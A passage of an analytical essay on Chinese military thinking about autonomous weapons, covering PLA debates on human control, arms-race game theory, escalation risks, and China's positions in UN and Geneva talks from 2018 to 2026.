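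Large drone fleets also favour autonomy. Ten thousand drones with one pilot each would need 10,000 pilots, but if one operator can control 96, as a Chinese maker claims, 105 operators are enough. Using fewer operators does not reduce the number of targets to approve, however. At a minute each, one officer would need more than an hour and a half to approve 96 targets, and would be tempted to approve them as a group.

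However, the PLA has about two million active troops, and ten officers could clear the same list in under ten minutes. Drones that fly to fixed coordinates need approval only once, perhaps weeks before launch. Cheap drones are a good reason to automate the flying, but a much weaker reason to remove the officer who approves the target.

### Little experience and visible progress

The PLA's lack of combat experience could also favour machines indirectly. Officers who have never fought might come to rely on software that has run thousands of simulated battles, and then let it act. Zhang and Meng come close to arguing for that reliance. They want a database of past wars, exercises and peacetime operations that commanders can consult through a large AI model, so that the whole army can accumulate skill in command.

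Commanders' inexperience does not by itself explain a preference for autonomous weapons, because inexperienced commanders need advice, and advice does not require a weapon that fires by itself. PLA officers use the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that none of the 52 articles they reviewed proposed AI as a remedy for such failings.

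Simulated experience is also an uncertain substitute for real combat experience. In May 2020 Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang advised readers of PLA Daily to use computer wargames to understand a problem rather than to predict results, because chance makes the outcomes of real battles vary too widely. They added that the most famous successful wargames, such as Japan's rehearsal of the attack on Pearl Harbor, came before computers.

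Careers and budgets could matter more. Xi has repeatedly called for intelligentization without saying how to measure it. Officers who want to show progress and companies that want contracts therefore have a reason to prefer projects that look intelligent to a visitor, such as a drone swarm, over less visible work, such as a common data format.

The evidence for this incentive is indirect. In November 2026 Zhang Xicheng complained in PLA Daily that even advanced equipment becomes "tech ornaments" (科技摆件) when data does not flow and trained people are lacking. Zhang also warned against leaving new systems in laboratories and on display stands. These complaints suggest that some units value appearances, but Zhang did not name any or claim that anyone had been promoted for doing so.

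Rewarding impressive demonstrations may not produce many autonomous weapons. A demonstration has to work only once, on a range that engineers have prepared, and a remote-controlled robot can impress visitors as much as an autonomous one. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon in a large exercise also risks hitting his own troops, which would be more likely to end his career than a dull demonstration.

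### Rules in place of orders

On 12 November 2026, PLA Daily published the clearest recent account of how these pressures might combine. In it, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng named three drivers of intelligentization. The first is technology. They say software now matches or exceeds people at recognising images, planning routes and drawing up plans, though the claim about drawing up plans is the hardest to check.

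Their second driver is competition. Major countries have published military AI strategies and raised spending, and none wants to fall clearly behind. The third is military need. Staffs cannot process all the data that informatization brings, and enemy swarms are too unpredictable for plans made in advance. Sheng and colleagues want the PLA to "use intelligence to defeat intelligence" (以智克智). This extends the argument from planning software to weapons, because a defence that waits for orders from headquarters will lose if the enemy's swarm reacts in seconds.

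They propose to replace centralised control with rules. Headquarters would write common rules of engagement, limits of authority and methods of coordination beforehand, then leave decisions to many "micro decision centres", which would sense, judge and act within those rules. For example, instead of ordering an attack on one lorry, a headquarters might tell its drones to attack anything shaped like a missile launcher inside a certain valley until six in the evening.

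People still decide under this scheme, but they do so before anyone has seen the target. An officer looking at the picture might notice that a supposed launcher is a crane lorry of much the same shape, or that refugees are sheltering beside a real one, but whoever writes the rule for the valley may not think of either case.

Sheng and colleagues describe a path from humans in the loop to humans on the loop, which "may" ultimately lead to humans out of the loop. This is a forecast in a signed article. They also insist that the last stage is not simply "unmanned" and that greater autonomy requires more supervision. In their account, people would design the rules and remain the final arbiters. But a person out of the loop does not learn of an individual attack in time to rule on it. People could therefore be the final arbiters only of the system as a whole, by stopping it or rewriting its rules.

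### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Competition may be the most powerful of the three drivers because it can influence even leaders who dislike the weapons. Zhang Xicheng compared intelligentized war to a quiz question that the PLA must answer and must be the first to buzz in on. Zhang wrote that an army half a beat late would find it hard to overtake on the bend. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi had also used the image of overtaking on a bend in 2017, to promise that a late starter could win.

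In the PLA Daily article of May 2020 that called military AI a prisoner's dilemma, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei wrote that states would take risks with unreliable systems because AI could help win a strategic advantage and no great power dares to fall behind. The table shows this as payoffs, China's first and America's second, with higher numbers better. "Deploy" means fielding weapons that attack without human approval.

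| | United States restrains | United States deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **China restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **China deploys** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the United States holds back, China gets 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If the United States deploys, China gets 2 by deploying and 1 by holding back. China does better by deploying in either case, and the same is true for the United States. Both therefore deploy and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

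The result depends on the value of 4 for deploying alone. Xu and Yang themselves warned that immature systems would cause accidents, and that accidents would be more likely when several systems operated together. Suppose that attacks on friendly troops, civilian deaths and unplanned clashes reduce that value to 2.5.

| | United States restrains | United States deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **China restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
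| **China deploys** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now neither side gains by breaking mutual restraint. But neither wants to be the only one restraining itself, so mutual deployment is stable too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and its outcome depends on trust. If *p* is the probability that the Americans restrain themselves, China's expected payoff is 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from restraint and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from deployment. Restraint is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. Good defences against drones would lower that threshold. If they raised the payoff for restraining alone from 1 to 1.5, restraint would be better whenever *p* was above one-half.

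The second table favours deployment by leaving out accidents when both sides deploy, though they would presumably happen then too. If they reduced that payoff by the same 1.5, it would fall from 2 to 0.5, and each side would do better to hold back whatever the other did. Much of the disagreement about an arms race is therefore about how often the weapons would fail and how much harm the failures would do.

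Which table fits better probably depends on how the weapon is used. In a war that has already begun, a few accidents may seem minor beside defeat, so the first table fits better. The second is more plausible for armed drones that patrol near a rival in peacetime, where the military gain is small and one mistake could start a war. Neither table fits missile defence well, because a system that shoots down missiles threatens the other side much less than one that hunts vehicles.

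Trust is the harder problem because neither side can see the other's software. Even if China preferred mutual restraint, it would still deploy, as in the first table, unless it believed that the chance of American restraint exceeded two-thirds. If the game is repeated with the same payoffs, mutual restraint can last if each side values next year at least half as much as this year and responds to any breach by deploying immediately and permanently. This works only if each side can detect the other's breaches.

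### How each side helps the other's advocates

American officials use China's programmes to justify their own. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The Pentagon thus calls its own goal "dominance", a word that overstates what most Chinese authors mean by 算法优势. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes the strategy as partly a response to China's military build-up. The strategy requires the newest AI models to reach American forces within 30 days of their public release.

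In July Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put almost all drone programmes under one manager to try to keep pace with adversaries, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026). The Pentagon has also requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2027. That is about 240 times the $225 million the group began with, and more than the $52.8 billion sought for the whole Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief. Chinese planners are unlikely to ignore the request, even though it has not yet been funded.

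Hegseth then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The command, which should start in late 2027, will develop autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*. An internal memo of 30 November sets near-term deadlines for creating it, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The name is a poor guide to how independent the weapons will be, since many of the drones may have human operators. From Beijing, the command still looks like the competition that Sheng and colleagues described less than three weeks before the memo.

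So each side can quote the other, but this does not prove that either would stop if the other did. Both have also watched the war in Ukraine. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an American argument for faster progress, takes the software that Ukraine and Russia have fielded as the standard to meet. If the war is the main reason both sides are pursuing autonomous weapons, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave much of that reason in place.

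Unverified claims can also drive the exchange. A Chinese company has commercial reasons to call its swarm autonomous, and an American official can cite the broadcast when asking for money. Bassler and Noon urged the US military to talk more openly about the PLA's work on AI. More openness could correct exaggerations or spread them, depending on whether officials distinguish what the PLA has built from what its suppliers advertise.

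Signs of American restraint are less likely to influence China. In a June 2026 letter to the Pentagon about Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, Senator Ruben Gallego asked whether the Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to limiting and investigating civilian harm (Gallego, 2026). Such questions may slow an American programme, but they reassure China only if Chinese officers hear of them and believe they have an effect.

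### Escalation

Xu and Yang worried most that AI would give an opponent less time to respond. They imagined AI that, as soon as a war begins, picks out targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers and designs rapid strikes against them. Each side would then be more tempted to strike first. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found the same reasoning in other Chinese articles. They add that the PLA's strategy of "active defence" has a strong offensive element and could encourage such strikes.

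Unmanned craft are also easy to misread. A submarine drone sent to listen looks much like one sent to attack, and Xu and Yang thought an opponent might mistake the first for the second. The danger could be greater when both sides use autonomous patrols. Suppose two governments each let their drones fire immediately, but only in response to an attack. If a faulty sensor on one drone wrongly detects an attack, that drone fires, the other side's drone fires back, and nearby drones join in before any officer has read a report.

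Cheap weapons and low casualties could make leaders more willing to start a war, as Xu and Yang also warned. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that this danger grows as the weapons improve, because fewer of the attacker's own soldiers die, even if fewer civilians are killed too. Their argument assumes that public anger at casualties restrains leaders, but it may restrain the Communist Party less than an elected government because the Party controls the news.

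Losing a machine instead of a person can also make it easier for leaders not to retaliate. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. Calling it off would have been harder if a pilot had died. Drones may therefore make small clashes more frequent but each one easier to contain, as long as people still decide how to respond.

### Outputs that nobody can explain

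Chinese leaders who want the war control that China Brief described have good reason to fear autonomous weapons that react to one another. Sheng and colleagues treat this kind of danger as a fault of the whole system. Poisoned data, a cyberattack or a deceived sensor could make one node fail, and autonomous decisions would then spread the failure until the system collapsed. The researchers suggest decentralised networks and monitoring software that isolates faulty parts.

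They also warn that AI is a "black box". Officers may not notice a misjudgement in time or find out why it happened, and it may be unclear who is to blame. They want every system to pass stability tests before it enters service and to record how it reaches each result. When a system's confidence is low, they want it to hand the decision to a person.

If the system referred only the most doubtful fifth of cases to an officer, the 3.7-minute cycle would fall to an average of 2.9 minutes, recovering most of the time lost to human review. But a good decoy looks exactly like a launcher, so the software would misidentify it with high confidence and not refer it to an officer.

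The testing proposal conflicts with the same article's call for software that keeps learning during a war. Sheng and colleagues want this because the side that adapts faster increases its lead. But the earlier test doesn't cover software that has since changed, so the PLA would have to test every update, which takes time, or rely on untested updates.

Distrust holds back the use of planning software. A contributor to PLA Daily wrote in November 2026 that technology had not removed uncertainty from command but had hidden it in every link of the chain. A general would be rash to commit a division to a plan that comes without reasons. Distrust restrains target recognition least, because engineers can count its mistakes, yet this is the software closest to the decision to fire. The distrust may also fade, since an officer who has seen 500 correct identifications will probably check the next one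 less carefully.

### What only people can do

On 3 December 2026 a contributor to PLA Daily argued that the answer to the challenge of algorithms is to reaffirm that human wisdom cannot be replaced in decisions about war. In this view, algorithms are better at rapid calculation, finding patterns and processing information, but it is people who understand complex situations, grasp the nature of war, judge values and bear final responsibility.

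Better software could weaken the claims about understanding, but not the argument about responsibility, because an army cannot court-martial a program, however well it chooses targets. Even so, an officer can be responsible without approving each attack. The PLA could hold an officer answerable for every target a drone chose after the officer released it, as it can for mines the officer ordered troops to lay. It is doubtful that an officer would accept this if nobody can predict what the drone will do. An officer who expects to be punished for the drone's mistakes has a strong reason to keep it under close control.

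The argument has a long history in the PLA. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that 34 of the 52 articles they reviewed discussed cooperation between people and machines, and some writers cited Marxist or Maoist teaching that people decide wars. One called total autonomy for machines "a disaster for the whole human race". A minority expected machines eventually to replace people because war would become too fast and complex. Most wanted people to keep strategic command but would accept limited human control over machines in tactical fighting, so praise of human judgement does not rule out considerable autonomy at the front.

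The PLA also has an institutional interest in keeping human soldiers. It regards political education and willpower as advantages over its enemies, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan suggest that AI could make both less important. Drones have no morale to raise, so political officers would lose influence in a largely unmanned force. The PLA's insistence on human soldiers slows its move towards autonomy, and may partly reflect these officers' interest in protecting their position.

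### Party control and the junior officer

Centralised command is probably the most effective constraint on autonomous weapons today. An army that requires colonels to get permission before firing is unlikely to let drones fire without it. In October 2026 a contributor to PLA Daily called for more flexible command, with "dynamic authorisation" and quick recovery from damage, but only if command stays centralised and unified.

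The same habit adds to the pressure for autonomy. If a request has to pass through two more levels and each takes a minute, approval takes three of the fast cycle's 5.7 minutes, or 53 percent. This delay is a reason to write rules in advance, so that the general decides once instead of a hundred times. Bassler and Noon found that Chinese theorists expect AI to improve centralised decisions greatly. They also warn that a highly centralised process is vulnerable. If an enemy destroys the centre, either junior officers or machines must be able to carry on.

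Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that the Party commands the gun and must never let the gun command the Party. His concern was loyalty, so the principle need not forbid weapons that choose their own targets. The Party put commissars beside its generals because it feared they might follow their own interests. A drone has no interests of its own, so it cannot join a faction, take a bribe or refuse an order to fire.

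This makes it politically attractive to replace orders with rules. The leadership must trust a captain's judgement to let the captain use initiative, whereas a drone under Sheng and colleagues' scheme applies a rule that headquarters wrote. Leaders could therefore keep more power by spreading decisions among thousands of machines than among thousands of officers, which may appeal to a leadership that has removed most of its senior commanders.

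This comparison overstates the drone's reliability, however. A drone follows its software, which may not do what its commander intended, and anyone who can change the software can control the drone, whether an enemy hacker, a corrupt contractor or an engineer with a grievance. A corrupted update could reach every drone of the same type overnight, whereas a disloyal colonel controls only one regiment. The Party would need to supervise the people who write and distribute the software as closely as it now supervises generals, which would be difficult because few political commissars can read code.

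Party control will probably slow the adoption of autonomous weapons where an attack could start or widen a war, because the leadership wants to make that decision itself. Once it has decided to fight, and has set the area and the permitted targets, the same desire for control may lead it to prefer machines to junior officers. The division of authority that Yuan Yun and colleagues proposed in 2019 fits this pattern, but the Central Military Commission has published no order adopting it.

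## 2018 to 2026: China's position on limiting autonomous weapons

China's most detailed official statements on autonomous weapons come from its diplomats, not from the Central Military Commission. The diplomats made most of these statements in Geneva, at talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict, such as mines or blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any party can block a new protocol.

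### A ban on use only

On 13 April 2018, the last day of a week of talks, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Wareham (2018) describes this as a first for China in *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, which then had 26 names, but marked it with an asterisk because Chinese delegates had told campaigners that they wanted to ban the use of such weapons and not their development or production.

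The United States, Russia, Britain and France rejected new law at that meeting. China was therefore the only permanent member of the UN Security Council asking for any treaty.

On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, as Kania points out in CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). The two announcements are consistent, because a ban on use alone would still let the air force develop, build and store any number of swarms, ready for use if a war made the government change its mind.

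There is a precedent for banning the use of a weapon but not its production. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which Chinese diplomats have suggested as a model, bans the use and transfer of those weapons but not their production. That protocol is easier to enforce than a ban on using autonomous weapons would be, because a blinded soldier is evidence that somebody used a laser, while the wreckage of a drone does not show whether a person approved its last attack.

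### Five features and two drones

Chinese diplomats also submitted a paper in April 2018 that listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon. Kania noted in Lawfare, an American website on law and security, that the paper described these weapons very narrowly, "with many exclusions". China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) kept the same five features and proposed that states consider banning weapons with "all of the five".

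Imagine two small armed drones that each spend an hour searching a valley for missile launchers and attack any they find without human approval. Neither drone's software changes in flight. An operator can recall the first by radio, but the second has no receiver, so nobody can stop it after launch.

| Feature | Drone that an operator can recall | Drone that nobody can recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality: a large enough warhead and the means to deliver it | Yes | Yes |
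| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the entire task | Doubtful, since an operator could step in | Yes |
| No way to stop it once it has started | No | Yes |
| Kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it attacks only launchers | No, it attacks only launchers |
| Learns by itself and gains abilities beyond what people expected | No | No |
| Covered by the proposed ban | No | No |

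Both drones choose their targets without human approval, but the ban would cover neither. It would cover the second drone only if its makers also let it attack anything it encountered and learn abilities they had not foreseen. Such a drone might attack the army that launched it, so armies would be unlikely to buy one. Even then, the ban would not apply if the drone had a working stop command. An ordinary land mine arguably has the first four features, since it kills whoever steps on it and nobody can call it off, but it does not learn.

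### Acceptable and unacceptable weapons

In December 2021, between the two papers with the five features, China submitted a more general position paper on military AI, in which it asked countries, especially major ones, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". The Chinese word for "advantage" is 优势, as in 算法优势. Because the request covers only "absolute" advantage, PLA theorists who want a better planning tool could accept it more easily than those who want to disable the enemy's AI. The Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, an Indian analysis, concludes that Beijing wanted to present itself as a responsible international player.

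In the 2022 paper, the diplomats divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" systems, which states would ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. A weapon with all five features is unacceptable. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always stay under human control and comply with the laws of war, and people must be able to suspend it "at any time".

The recallable drone could qualify as acceptable if its software reliably distinguished launchers from other vehicles. The other drone has too few of the five features to be unacceptable, but it cannot be acceptable because nobody can suspend it. Many of the weapons that worry campaigners would also fit neither category, and the diplomats did not explain how states should treat them.

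If governments took "at any time" literally, the standard would be demanding. Jamming could turn the first drone into the second mid-flight. The defence university's swarm, which kept searching when researchers jammed it, would then be acceptable only if its drones held their fire until contact returned. But the diplomats let each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, so in practice the PLA could decide for itself whether its drones meet the standard.

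The 2022 paper's proposal would also restrict almost none of the software behind algorithmic advantage. The diplomats split the "killing chain" into the same four steps as the PLA theorists' decision cycle. They argued that autonomy at some of these steps need not make a weapon indiscriminate, and that general bans could weaken countries' legitimate defence. Their proposal would allow software that sorts reports and recommends strikes, and most of the drones that carry out its plans.

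By November 2025 China's stated position was vaguer. China's *Working paper* (2025) calls the Geneva convention the "most appropriate forum" for the subject, supports decisions by consensus and asks for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns. It does not mention a ban, a binding protocol or the two categories. These omissions may not mean that China had dropped its proposal, because the paper covers the whole convention and much of it describes Chinese help with clearing mines.

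China also took little part in the detailed bargaining that followed. Automated Decision Research, which tracks governments' positions, counted contributions at the March 2026 expert talks in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). China is not among the 26 countries it lists as speaking five times or more, with Russia first and the United States fourth. By September, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft.

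### Votes and summits

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. Its supporters called the problem urgent and asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views in a report. The vote was 152 in favour and four against, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained.

China's abstention is odd because it had asked for a protocol five years earlier and the resolution imposed no obligations. It may have abstained because the General Assembly decides by majority vote, so moving the work there from Geneva could lead to a treaty that China could not block.

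On 29 October 2026 an Assembly committee voted on a stronger text, which called on the parties in Geneva to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for it, nine abstained, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, does not name the countries that abstained, so it is unclear whether China supported the text or abstained.

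China has become less willing to sign the non-binding declarations produced by a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. It endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. It sent a delegation to the Seoul summit in September 2024 but was not among the 61 countries that endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final declaration, and neither China nor the United States did. The United States had endorsed the Seoul blueprint, so China's refusals were not simply a response to American withdrawal.

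### The nuclear understanding and the Shenzhen meeting

Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this statement in their published accounts of the meeting. The two presidents also agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", a phrase Chinese diplomats had used in their 2022 paper.

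The Lima commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" such a decision, which would include judging whether an attack is under way. Under the Lima wording, Xi would still formally be in control if he accepted a software report of incoming missiles and the response it recommended. China and the United States announced no means of checking each other's compliance.

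Xi probably gave up little in the agreement, since he insists on personal command of the armed forces and so has no reason to give nuclear decisions to a machine. The agreement is still valuable as the first limit on military AI that the two presidents had agreed on.

Xi may have gone further with President Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reports an agreement that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which would cover far more than nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, limits the agreement to "major" decisions and adds that neither side has explained how it will work. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, because an officer who writes the drones'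 rules for an area in the morning is involved in every attack they make there that afternoon.

### Geneva, November 2026

The parties to the convention met from 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the experts' work. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had asked for a binding treaty within a year, and a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.

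*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes cuts to the text during the last night. Under the draft at about two in the morning, governments were to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

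The parties adopted that version shortly before five on Saturday, 21 November. They have until 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus. They left open whether it will be legally binding or ban anything, and which weapons it will cover. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but also a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

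There is little public evidence of what the Chinese delegation said. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, lists China among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. This description is loose, because the group also includes European and NATO states, yet Britain, France and Germany appear again among the countries that resisted a new law. Løvold names only Russia and the United States as obstacles. China therefore probably did not lead the opposition, but it is unclear whether its delegates argued for a binding text or merely did not object to one.

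| Date | Proposal | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | New law on fully autonomous weapons | For, limited to use | Against | Against |
| December 2023 | Assembly resolution asking for a report | Abstained | For | Against |
| October 2026 | Committee resolution calling for negotiations | Did not vote against | Against | Against |
| November 2026 | Binding protocol | Reportedly willing | Reluctant | Refused the word "negotiate" |

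The United States and Russia both prefer voluntary guidelines to a protocol. Diplomats told the Guardian that in Geneva the Americans were looking for wording everyone could accept, while the Russians were deliberately wasting time. China has officially been the most open of the three to a treaty since 2018, although the treaty it described would ban very little.

### Sincere limits or a free hand

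China's diplomats may mean what they say. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, calls the 2018 definition "somewhat narrow" but notes that China still endorsed a legally binding instrument when it proposed that definition. The diplomats may see the danger as a machine that nobody can stop, which would also alarm a Party that wants to control every use of force. This reading explains why China's 2018 paper emphasises termination and unexpected learning, and why Xi accepted the sentence on nuclear weapons. It also fits the defence ministry's criticism of American AI in March 2026 and PLA Daily's call for red lines that November.

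The sincere reading does not explain why the diplomats would require all five features. Someone who fears a machine that nobody can stop should want to ban it even if it attacks only tanks. This reading also does not easily explain China's abstention in 2023 or its silence while other governments worked on the draft.

Sceptics such as Kania think China's position is deliberately ambiguous, putting pressure on rivals while leaving Chinese programmes unrestricted. The five features, the exemption for development, the freedom of each state to set its own measures and the preference for a forum where China has a veto are consistent with this view.

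But a ban that doesn't cover Chinese drones wouldn't cover American ones either. If the proposal constrains the United States, it must do so through public opinion, for example by leading American voters or engineers to ask why Washington rejects a treaty that Beijing supports. The Party faces much less of that pressure at home. The sceptical reading is therefore stronger as a claim about reputation than about law. Even so, it doesn't explain why China neither voted for the harmless 2023 resolution nor signed the Seoul blueprint, since both would have brought it easy praise.

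China may not have a single intention, although both readings assume it does. The air force officers who announced the swarm contest in 2018 may never have spoken to the diplomats in Geneva, whose job is to keep China on good terms with the many developing countries that want a treaty. In that case, the diplomats could easily have won the military's approval, since their proposal would not have restricted anything the PLA planned to build. The available evidence suggests that the Chinese government would accept a ban on weapons that nobody can control but has not offered to give up any weapon it wants.

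China's record doesn't show whether it would accept a binding treaty, because it has never had to give anything up by supporting one. The United States and Russia were certain to refuse a treaty in 2018, and Russia could block one in 2026. If Russia drops its objections before 2028, Chinese delegates will have to accept a binding text or block it themselves.
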